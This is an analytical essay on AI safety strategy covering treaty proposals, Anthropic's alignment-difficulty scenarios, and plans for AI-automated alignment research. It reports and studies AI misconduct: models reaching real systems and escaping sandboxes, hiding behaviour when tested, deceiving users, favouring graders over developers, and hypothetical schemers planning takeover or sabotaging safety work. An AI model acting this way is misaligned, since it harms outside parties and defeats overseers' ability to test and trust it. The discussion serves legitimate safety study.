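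The critic wanted to restrict the spread of knowledge. Only people with security clearances would learn about advanced methods, and passing them on would be a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would work permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that neither country would see the secrecy as a threat. Ideally, governments would close the AI companies. The critic pointed out that Google had freely published the transformer, which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on.

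Defenders of Plan A replied that it does try to slow research on algorithms. Regulators can hold back dangerous methods, and companies have less reason to invest in discoveries they must immediately give to rivals. One of the plan's authors added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims. The author was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them and a way to limit the harm.

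The critic's example counts somewhat against the second part of that reply. Google published the transformer voluntarily, and rapid progress followed, so a duty to publish may not discourage research much. It might even attract researchers who want recognition. A podcaster in the discussion said that Romeo Dean, another of the authors, found that argument compelling and agreed that regulation would have to provide most of the slowdown.

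Another reader doubted that regulation could do that. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI slightly smarter. American regulators get complaints about it, along with complaints about a European AI that is biased against minorities and a data centre that is harming fish. By the time they raise it with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The reader thought such a system could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and trusted governments more to control physical things such as chip factories.

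The critic's alternative has a similar weakness. If inspectors from both countries worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. When asked how the deal would survive that, the critic said there would still be a 95% chance of extinction within three years. The secrecy was only meant to delay the discovery, in the hope of a miracle in the meantime.

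Both sides therefore depend on such an algorithm being hard to find. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) cited researchers' long failure to build brain-like AI as evidence of this difficulty, but allowed that advances in neuroscience might make the algorithm easier to find. An algorithm found during Plan A would do more damage than one found under Plan S or Plan A*, because there would be far more computers to run it on.

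### Whether planning for an unlikely world helps create it

The critic, who admitted to only skimming *AI 2040*, had a good reason for wanting a plan in advance, which is that political will might not last long. Suppose there is a 10% chance that political will appears, and half the time it fades before governments can negotiate a deal and build the equipment to verify it. If preparation cuts that to a quarter of the time, the chance of a working deal rises from 5% to 7.5%. By Lifland's figures, that would lower the overall risk by about 1.2 percentage points if the alternative was a race. Kokotajlo therefore wants engineers to start building verification devices now.

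A plan may also make political will more likely to appear, whereas preparing for End Hostilities doesn't make a Magic player more likely to draw it. A politician who sees that a deal could be verified, for example, may become more willing to propose one. The AI Futures Project has tried to use its plan to build political will. It followed the scenario with proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026 and a one-page policy summary in September, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The post *What's the Plan for Plan A Legislation* asked whether there was a bill to urge politicians to support, so the scenario made at least one reader want to campaign.

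There is little evidence yet that *AI 2040* has changed any government's policy. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance, but the US and China kept racing. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, gave Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, close to the range that Hamamoto reports.

Most of the detail may never reach politicians. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* predicts that people who haven't read the scenario will reduce it to a few sentences, such as that AI development should slow down and that this requires a deal with China. The detail is more useful to the people who would have to write or enforce a treaty, and it also exposes problems. The authors wrote a year-by-year story because they think most policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

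A detailed story can also encourage the planning fallacy by making an unlikely future feel likely. Readers of *AI 2040* found several political assumptions that are easy to overlook in the story. One doubted that presidential candidates would come to see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, and thought a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies. Another objected that the scenario treats China as having one set of interests, when a deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich might still weaken the leaders who would have to sign it. The reply was that those leaders would probably lose a race to the US, and that losing would put them in more danger than the deal would.

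*Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a mostly favourable review, predicts that the real future will be stranger and harder to understand than the story. That is a good reason to prefer preparations that don't depend on the story's details. Kokotajlo's shorter list of policies includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to split their computing power between customers and research, for example 80% to 20%. Some of these policies would help under weaker plans too. The scenario's alignment roadmap is for a responsible company under Plan C, as *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains.

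Describing several plans also lets politicians choose the wrong parts. The authors worry that a government might adopt the sabotage in Plan B without the slowdown meant to follow it. The US would then face all the dangers of a race, along with a greater risk of war and a more powerful president.

### Amodei's pacing proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something weaker than Plan A in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law that would make the leading AI companies assess the risks of their systems, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

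This is closest to Plan C+, since it relies on domestic regulation and doesn't require China's agreement. On Greenblatt's scale, a single wait is as long as the shortest lead in Plan C. Four waits would take 8 to 12 months, which would be nearly enough for Plan B if companies couldn't make up the time elsewhere. That is also longer than the roughly six months that MIRI's team expected an American pause to last before a Chinese company caught up.

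Kokotajlo is less worried about China catching up. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers mostly build on American progress, so slowing the US would slow them too. If so, a law like Amodei's could be a step towards Plan A. Lifland estimates that, compared with a race, Plan C+ lowers risk by 20 points and Plan A by 47. So campaigning for Amodei's law would be better if the same effort could raise its chance of passing at least two and a half times as much as the chance of a deal with China.

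David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, often by burdening competitors. Large companies can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than small ones, so the objection has some force if the law covers small companies. It applies less well to the compulsory wait, which would delay whichever company had just built the strongest model while its rivals caught up.

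Whatever its merits, the objection matters because Trump would probably have to sign any such law passed before 2029. Without such a law, a company could still choose to wait, but its competitors might not, which is the situation in Plan C.

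## Anthropic's bet across easy, intermediate and hard alignment

If no law or treaty slows AI development, its safety will depend mainly on what AI companies do and on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody knows. Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable AI systems partly to study how to make such systems safe, and it tries to choose research that will be useful whether alignment is easy, difficult or impossible.

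### Three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely enough. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI does much of the rating by applying written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one.

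If alignment is easy, a catastrophe from misaligned AI is unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and the company might turn to helping policymakers with other disruption from AI. In the intermediate scenario, its main job is to find safe ways of training powerful AI and get other developers to use them. In the pessimistic scenario, it would collect evidence that safety methods don't work and raise the alarm, so that governments and others could stop dangerous systems from being built. If alignment is nearly impossible, Anthropic thinks the right response might be to halt AI progress while researchers catch up.

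Anthropic therefore wants better methods for making AI safe and better ways to measure how safe an AI is. Even if the methods fail, their failure is a warning, and good measurements would help convince other people of the danger. But Anthropic also wrote that the most dangerous scenarios might look like the easy one until someone builds a very powerful AI. It concluded that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

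In an online discussion of the document, an Anthropic researcher declined to give official probabilities but said that opinions within the company varied widely and averaged out to something like an even spread, because there was almost no evidence either way. The researcher added that a chance of about 33% that the pessimistic scenario is true would be "absolutely terrifying".

Anthropic still had the document on its website in July 2026. The company's recent behaviour best fits the intermediate scenario. Amodei's pacing proposals stop short of the general pause that a nearly hopeless situation would call for.

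### What counts as intermediate

"Intermediate" difficulty could mean almost anything from a few months of engineering to a scientific revolution. Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) ranks worlds by which techniques would be enough to align an AI that could transform society. RLHF is enough at level 2 and Constitutional AI at level 3. At levels 8 to 10, experiments on weaker systems no longer help, and at level 10 alignment is impossible in principle.

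The intermediate range is roughly levels 4 to 7, where an AI can get perfect ratings from human supervisors and still be dangerous. The 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, gives an invented example from the lower end of this range. An AI assistant has learned to tell the truth whenever someone might catch it lying. A user asks whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, a question that no human expert can answer. The AI knows the policy will raise it, but says no because that is what its supervisor would like to hear. To deal with this, developers could use other AI systems to help people check answers they can't check alone, an approach called scalable oversight.

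At level 6, an AI that schedules a factory's work does the job excellently while secretly studying the factory's computer network. It plans to take over more computers, but only once it is sure of success, so a trap that offers it a smaller gain doesn't expose it. To detect the plan, developers would need to look inside the system. Mechanistic interpretability, which Anthropic called a "big, risky bet" in 2023, tries to work out what algorithms a neural network is running by examining its internal workings.

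Anthropic's intermediate range starts slightly lower on this scale. It includes worlds where developers can make a lot of progress by improving techniques like Constitutional AI, and harder ones where interpretability looks like the best hope.

### Taking the cheap gains first

The Anthropic researcher said the company's work in some ways focused more on the optimistic end of the range. Research there might raise the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30%, which made it the most efficient use of effort at the time.

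Martin's scale shows how such a gain could happen. Suppose that all ten levels are equally likely, that developers have mastered the techniques for levels 1 and 2, and that they will use them. Humanity then has a 20% chance of being in a world it can handle. Mastering level 3 raises that to 30%. Mastering level 8 also adds ten percentage points, but only if developers can handle levels 3 to 7 as well, and the work gets harder at higher levels. Martin suspects that the jumps in difficulty are especially big between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

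The researcher's other reasons for starting with simple methods were that these methods provide a baseline for better ones and that people learn from seeing how they fail. In many pessimistic scenarios, easy techniques appear to work and then fail subtly or abruptly, and nobody can study those failures without first having the techniques. Anthropic also had projects aimed at pessimistic scenarios, including interpretability and attempts to produce deceptive behaviour in small, harmless models.

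### Worlds that effort can affect

*Senses of Alignment By Default* reaches a similar conclusion from a policy perspective. It dates from November 2025 or later, since it uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy adopted that month. LessWrong automatically rejected a copy under its rule against text written or edited with a language model, but the argument is simple enough to judge on its merits. The post distinguishes five positions.

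| Position | What would prevent catastrophic misalignment | How likely the author finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong default | Nothing special, because intelligence brings good behaviour with it | Lacks strong evidence |
| Semi-weak default | Companies' ordinary commercial incentives | Low, but not negligible |
| Weak default | Those incentives plus normal levels of concern, social norms and regulation | Substantial |
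| Tractable | Unusual but achievable research, policy and caution | A bit below 50% |
| Intractable | Drastic limits on AI development | About the same as semi-weak default |

The author works on the tractable case without believing it is probably true. In the three "default" worlds, special effort is mostly unnecessary. In the intractable world, only stopping AI development would help, which is very hard to achieve. The tractable world is the most "affectable", meaning human choices make the most difference there. Another version of the post, *Different Senses of Alignment by Default*, adds that work on this world is less likely to be wasted than work on the default ones.

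Suppose the tractable world is 45% likely and the intractable one 10%. A project that adds two percentage points to the chance of survival in the tractable world adds 0.9 points overall. A campaign to halt AI, if it helped only in the intractable world, would have to add nine points there to match the project. Someone at MIRI might swap the two probabilities, and then the campaign would need to add less than half a point to match the project.

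Part of the conclusion follows from the author's definition of the tractable world (the "winnable world" of earlier sections) as one where special effort is both needed and likely to be enough. The definition doesn't show that such a world is anywhere near 45% likely, or that a particular project would help in it. The author also worries that policies designed for the intractable world could do harm in the tractable one.

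### Where trial and error fails

The alignment researcher John Wentworth reasons in much the same way but reaches nearly the opposite priorities. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth notes that engineers usually succeed by building something, finding its faults and fixing them. If that works for AI, he argues, people will probably survive. He concludes that AI kills everyone mainly in worlds where trial and error fails, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those worlds.

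Trial and error could fail in two well-known ways. AI might improve so suddenly that developers have to get a dangerous system right first time, or an AI might behave well during tests to deceive them. Wentworth thinks some simpler failures are more robust. For example, a software executive might pay programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and the programmers might fix some errors but also make the software fail silently. RLHF rewards an AI for looking good to the people who rate it, so it will also favour mistakes that they don't notice. Wentworth considers RLHF uniquely bad because it hides the faults that developers need to find for trial and error to work.

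People may also not know what to test for. Someone could ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works, and publish the plans without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Consulting a second AI doesn't necessarily help. A medieval lord who knew nothing of gunpowder couldn't tell which adviser to believe if one warned that a powder would explode and the other said it was for a magic ritual. Other faults take too long to appear. For example, the harm from leaded petrol became clear only after decades of use.

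Several people have defended trial and error. One reader replied that most technical progress comes from it, so methods without it will probably achieve less. They added that researchers can sometimes restate a problem in a form they can experiment on. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that accepts it everywhere. Its author isn't confident in this route, and thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail.

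### How one formula gives both answers

Anthropic's researcher and Wentworth could both be using the gain formula correctly. Suppose trial and error works in half of worlds and fails in the other half, and a team can aim its effort at either half. The table uses two sets of invented estimates of what the team would achieve.

| Worlds the team works on | Probability | Effect if easier worlds are still dangerous | Overall gain | Effect if easier worlds are nearly safe | Overall gain |
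| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial and error works | 50% | +20 points | **10** | +1 point | **0.5** |
| Trial and error fails | 50% | +2 points | **1** | +4 points | **2** |

The 20-point effect could be a rise from 40% to 60% in the chance of surviving an easier world. If people almost never survive the harder ones, their overall chance of survival rises from 20% to 30%, as in the researcher's example. In Wentworth's picture, people would probably survive the easier worlds anyway, so the same work might raise their chance only from 96% to 97%.

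The disagreement is mostly about leverage, which is how much a unit of effort changes the chance of success in a given world. With the leverage in the first pair of columns, a team should work on easier worlds even if it thinks trial and error has a 90% chance of failing, because it would gain 2 points there, compared with 1.8 in the harder worlds. With the leverage in the second pair, the team should work on harder worlds unless trial and error is at least 80% likely to work.

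Wentworth also thinks RLHF does damage in harder worlds. Suppose people have a 5% chance of surviving in those worlds, and hidden faults reduce it to 3%. The overall chance of survival then falls by one percentage point, which is small compared with a gain of ten points but twice as large as a gain of half a point.

The two sides most need to settle how well companies would handle worlds where alignment is easier without extra help. Companies have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, which supports Wentworth's view. But those reasons may not be enough in a race, and people can fail at problems they know how to solve. Both sides could accept a rule from Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, described by Martin, of working on methods that would reduce the risk in some scenarios and that nobody would otherwise develop. RLHF might once have met that standard, but every major developer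 now has its own reasons to use it.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

Anthropic wants to study the most advanced models because some safety methods work only on large models, and because it thinks some serious problems will appear only in systems close to human ability. But the company acknowledged in 2023 that safety research on powerful AI could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

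A critic in the discussion of *Core views on AI safety* argued that a portfolio can't spread this risk. A research group can divide its staff between easy and hard scenarios, but if it builds a more powerful AI, it does so whether alignment is easy or hard. If alignment is hard and dangerous abilities appear abruptly, building the AI may be the fatal mistake. The critic gave the example of three-digit addition, which models could hardly do until a slight increase in size raised their accuracy to about 80%. The critic wanted developers to stop building larger models and work out how the abilities of GPT-4 had emerged from those of GPT-3.

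The critic also suspected that spreading belief evenly across every scenario let Anthropic justify expansion against any objection. If someone objected that expansion would be disastrous if alignment were hard, the company could answer that alignment might be easy, and that if it turned out to be hard, the company could use evidence from its powerful models to raise the alarm. The critic thought Anthropic had explained too little about how the alarm would work or how the company would avoid raising it too late.

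Another participant described a problem that affects even honest companies. If several developers estimate the difficulty of alignment and each makes some random error, those who underestimate it most will see the strongest case for going ahead. They could set the pace for everyone, even if the average estimate is accurate.

### Surviving by luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, argued in 2023 that humanity could survive without handling AI well. Even assuming that the groups working on AI risk would hardly grow and would make no very surprising discoveries, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%. He called the idea "success without dignity", in reply to Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity".

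In his story, alignment proves easy for AI systems of roughly human ability. Training on huge amounts of human writing gives them a good grasp of what people mean by an instruction, and a little more training makes them follow it. Companies add fairly basic precautions, such as AI "watchdogs" that point out dangers in other AI systems. Trustworthy systems then greatly outnumber untrustworthy ones. The trustworthy systems might help people find a lasting solution to alignment, demonstrate the danger clearly enough for governments to act, or make computers secure enough for people to contain even very capable AI.

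Karnofsky didn't mean this to reassure anyone. He compared society's likely response to a bed net full of holes, which may still prevent malaria. If the outcome is that uncertain, many modest improvements could change it, including better security, monitoring and relations with regulators. He contrasted this with the view that people are doomed without a miracle and should only buy time and support brilliant researchers. He suspected this view appealed to people partly because they preferred research to dull or unpleasant work such as public relations.

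Pessimists answer that the story depends on too much going right. AI might advance quickly from human ability to something far stronger, before trustworthy systems had time to help. Soares doubts that developers can reach even human-level ability without creating an AI that has ambitious goals of its own. A few misaligned systems might also defeat many aligned ones if attack is easier than defence. Wentworth's example of the medieval lord also counts against relying on the watchdogs, since people would have to judge warnings about things they didn't understand.

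Karnofsky considered each of the three main objections plausible but less than 50% likely. If each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 21.6%. That is enough to support his claim that survival by luck is more than 10% likely, but it is also compatible with considerable pessimism. He also noted that the models of 2023 had undergone only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards, and guessed that this favourable condition would not last.

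### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, researchers had much more evidence about how AI systems behave. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but argues that this is weak evidence that later ones will be. People can still check what today's models do. Models have sometimes faked good behaviour in experiments, but they wrote their real reasons where researchers could read them.

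In early 2024 Hubinger gave separate estimates for three ways an AI might become catastrophically misaligned. He estimated a 5–10% chance that it would happen while a model learns to predict text, and a 10–15% chance that later training would bring out a harmful character the model had picked up from that text. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, because gaining resources and power helps with almost any such task.

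By November 2025, Hubinger had lowered the first and smallest estimate to 1–5%. If the others stayed the same and the three risks are independent, the midpoints imply that the chance of at least one catastrophic problem fell only from 37% to 34%. He thought the largest risk remained almost untested because developers had not yet done much training on long real-world tasks.

One reader thought Hubinger was too worried. The reader argued that alignment was on track because developers can learn from repeated failures, as engineers do when bridges collapse, and no single new model would be powerful enough to make a failure irreversible. Hubinger agreed that the current level of effort was working but expected the problem to become much harder. Another critic thought Hubinger was too optimistic. Hubinger had written that people were up to the challenge if they only had to remove faults they could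 easily detect, and the critic answered that governments and companies weren't taking the danger seriously enough to manage even that.

Both sides gained new material for their arguments in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

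Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

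In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because these incidents had left the company less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, explains the rating by arguing that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, that severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most other threats. The limitations it lists resemble Wentworth's fears: models may be better at hiding things than the company believes, may recognise tests more often, or may change suddenly as they grow.

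This reasoning received limited outside scrutiny. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the report to work from and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

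In November Anthropic again rated the risk as low, this time for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off area the model is supposed to stay in. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

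An optimist can point to this as trial and error working, because people saw a dangerous habit and later models largely lacked it. But Mythos 5.2 was also better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's attempt to measure this with interpretability tools. In 43% of the records that Anthropic audited, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

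A pessimist can therefore compare the improvement to the executive's dashboard, which stops showing errors that are still happening. Suppose someone thinks later training is equally likely to have fixed the habit or taught the model to hide it. If the good results had a 90% chance of appearing after a real fix and a 60% chance after concealment, seeing them should lower that person's probability of concealment only from 50% to 40%. Good results would be stronger evidence if Anthropic knew how the model behaved when it didn't suspect a test. cheema complains that the company says almost nothing about how much, or in which direction, test awareness changes the model's behaviour.

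OpenAI's experience is just as open to interpretation. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To an optimist, this is encouraging because the tests found the problem and the company gave up a valuable product. To a pessimist, it shows that a leading developer can still unintentionally train a more deceptive model, and that one better at deception might have passed the tests.

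The most direct evidence about training comes from Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Researchers at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, worked with OpenAI on versions of its o3 model from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Versions that had undergone more reinforcement learning more often chose what the grader would reward.

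This resembles the assistant at the lower end of Martin's intermediate range, which tells its supervisor what the supervisor wants to hear. It supports Wentworth's fear about training for approval, and it means the favourable condition in Karnofsky's story was weakening, as he had guessed it would. But the run left out safety training, so the result shows the effect of reinforcement learning alone, not how a finished product behaves. An optimist can add that researchers measured the tendency while it was still fairly harmless.

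The evidence as a whole counts against Anthropic's optimistic scenario, in which the methods of 2023 were already largely enough, because models were still breaking out of tests three years later. It does much less to separate the intermediate scenario from the pessimistic one, since in both we should expect visible faults, successful repairs and models that are increasingly aware of being tested.

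### Finding out which world is real

Because so much depends on how hard alignment is, some people want to measure its difficulty first. A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum defines an "alignment tax" as the time people would need to build AGI if they waited until they were more than 95% sure it was safe, divided by the time they will need as things stand. Its author guessed that sceptics of AI risk would put this ratio at about 1, leading AI companies at 1.1 to 1.5, and many researchers at places like MIRI at 2 or more.

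The author, who was only about 60% confident in the argument, thought discovering whether alignment is hard might be easier than solving it. Researchers could turn the competing intuitions into predictions about current systems, or try to produce the feared failures on a small scale. Companies could carry on with more confidence if alignment proved easy, but if it proved very hard and little time was left, the priority would be to convince everyone else.

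The value of testing whether alignment is easy or hard depends on how accurate the test is and how long it takes. Suppose easy and hard worlds are equally likely. Research would add six points in an easy world and nothing in a hard one, while campaigning for a halt would do the reverse. Guessing gains three points on average. A perfect test raises that to six, and a test that is right 70% of the time raises it to 4.2. A test that gives the answer "easy" in both worlds is no better than guessing. If even a perfect test uses up half the remaining time, and so halves what either kind of work can achieve, the average gain falls back to three points.

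One reply to the proposal described Anthropic's strategy as solving the easy parts first and using the rate of progress to estimate how hard the rest will be. This works only if people have really solved the easy parts and the later problems resemble them. Otherwise, work could advance steadily for years and then stop because one idea is missing.

Anthropic hopes interpretability will avoid this trap. It wrote in 2023 that if its models passed even very hard tests, researchers using other methods could hardly tell whether the world was one of the safest or one of the most dangerous. Hubinger is hopeful because a more capable AI may get better at acting aligned during a test without getting better at not thinking about the test. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is an early example of what interpretability tools can reveal. Hubinger also recommends "model organisms", AI systems that researchers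 make misaligned in a known way to check whether their methods detect and correct the misalignment.

The intermediate out would look less likely to work if these tools began to miss misalignment that researchers had planted, or if models that passed every internal check kept causing harm in real use. A sudden jump in ability that made earlier safety methods useless would be worse, because it might leave no time to respond. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario could be sudden and hard to spot, but it didn't specify how much evidence would make it call for a halt.

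## The bet that AI systems will do the alignment research

If alignment is hard and little time is left, human researchers may be too few and too slow to solve it. Many people who expect this are betting that AI systems will do most of the research.

OpenAI made the bet its official plan in July 2023, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on an enormous scale. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike, who went to Anthropic, said the team had struggled to get computing power.

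The plan continued after the team ended. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, the company might want Claude to align its own stronger successors. But The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying that whether anyone can solve alignment while AI fully automates its own improvement is "something we are least certain about", because rare faults could become more frequent from one generation to the next.

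### The roadmap attached to AI 2040

The most detailed current version is the alignment roadmap that Greenblatt and a co-author wrote to accompany *AI 2040*. It is written for a responsible company under Plan C that is one to 12 months ahead of its rivals and whose leaders are willing to slow down for several months.

| Stage | When it begins | Who does the safety research | Who makes the decisions |
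| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Already under way | People, helped by AI | People |
| Supervised use | AI roughly triples the research staff's output | People and AI, under heavy monitoring | People |
| Pause | AI is capable enough to take over the research, if it can be trusted | Mostly AI, held at that level of ability | People |
| After the handover | Tests suggest that the AI can be trusted | AI | AI |

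During supervised use, the company assumes that its systems might be scheming, which means secretly pursuing their own aims. It relies on "control", a set of safeguards meant to prevent disaster even if they are. Greenblatt and his co-author worry most that the systems will plant hidden goals in their successors, and next that they will sabotage the safety research itself. Researchers test whether their methods would catch a schemer by trying them on model organisms, which are deliberately misaligned systems that Hubinger also recommends using.

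The company then stops making its AI more capable and spends most of its lead on deciding whether to trust it. It waits until this point because more capable systems get more safety work done per month, and because the roadmap assumes that the risk before then is fairly low if the safeguards work. The tests have to cover work that is hard to check. Researchers might ask the AI to rediscover unpublished alignment ideas, or to design a rocket without any test launches. People can check the answers to these tasks afterwards, even though the AI can't check them while it works.

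After the handover, AI systems build their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. They must be aligned, wise and competent enough that each generation makes the next one better in all three respects, though their alignment doesn't have to be perfect. They might then give rivals a cheap alignment method, persuade governments to regulate, or stay ahead.

Greenblatt and his co-author don't expect companies to be this careful. They think companies will probably go past the right stopping point without ever deciding to hand over, and continue until people are too slow to follow what the AI systems are doing. They say a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows the roadmap, but they still recommend the roadmap as the best use of a short lead.

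### Five conditions

The bet pays off only if five things are true. The table gives each an invented probability, then splits the possible worlds into two equally likely groups, one favourable and one unfavourable.

| Condition | Overall | Favourable worlds | Unfavourable worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is useful for alignment research before it is too dangerous to use | 70% | 90% | 50% |
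| It doesn't withhold effort or mislead people | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| People can check its results | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| The company spends enough computing power on safety | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| There is enough time | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| All five | 5.3% if independent | 41% | 0.1% |

If the conditions are independent, the bet has about a 1 in 19 chance of succeeding. But they probably share causes. A cautious company is more likely both to pay for safety research and to slow down for it. An AI that reasons in readable English is both easier to check and less able to mislead anyone. With the split in the table, the chance that all five conditions hold is 21%, four times as high, although each condition is as likely as before. However strong the correlation, the chance that all five hold can't exceed 50%, the chance of the least likely condition.

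Some of the connections between conditions lower the total instead of raising it. For example, fast progress brings useful systems sooner but leaves less time to use them. If meeting the first four conditions makes the fifth 30% likely instead of 50%, the total falls to 3.2%.

Correlation also changes how much it helps to work on one condition, the kind of work Ladish defended against Yudkowsky's warning about stacked assumptions. A project that raises the chance that people can check the results by ten percentage points adds about one point to the bet's chances if the conditions are independent, and 2.6 points with the split in the table.

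The time condition is hard to meet because alignment research is harder to speed up than ordinary AI research. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that the speed-up for safety work is the speed-up for AI research raised to the power of 0.6. If AI made research staff 15 times as productive in general, safety research would go only about five times as fast, and the gap would widen with each further speed-up unless the company paused.

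The one published figure on computing power is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in a single week of July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That is well below the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023, but the two are shares of different totals, and Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. Yudkowsky doubts that money is what's missing. In 2023, in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he said that AI companies could spend perhaps ten times as much on alignment and still not do 10% of what they need to, partly because nobody knows how to turn money into the necessary knowledge.

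### Proposals that nobody can check

Yudkowsky's main objection concerns the third condition. Developers can train an AI to play chess because anyone can see who won. But they can't tell whether a plan for aligning a superintelligence works until someone relies on it, so they can only train an AI to produce plans that people approve of. People who have studied alignment for years still can't agree on whose ideas are any good.

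Suppose one proposal in 100 would work, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. About 15% of the proposals they accept will then work. If the AI learns what reviewers like, and they start accepting 30% of the bad ones, they will find more proposals convincing than before, but only about 3% of the ones they accept will work.

He also thinks an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. In his view, a weak system has no useful ideas, and one clever enough to have them understands AI and people well enough to fool its reviewers. The roadmap therefore depends on a level of ability in between, where AI can do everything the best human researchers do and people can still contain it. Greenblatt and his co-author expect safeguards to hold slightly beyond that level, but say this is uncertain.

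The bet could fail even if the AI is honest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines how this could happen without scheming. It starts from the fact that researchers can't let a powerful AI act freely to see whether it causes harm. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the system they care about. People make that sort of judgement badly. Nineteenth-century physicists were sure that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and it took new experiments and a new theory to change their minds. Alignment researchers may never find a similar mistake if they can't safely run the experiment that would expose it.

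Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than a person's. Training for approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss, as Wentworth said of RLHF, and an AI will make some mistakes that no person would. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also expect there to be far more research to read, and some of the arguments may eventually be beyond any human reader.

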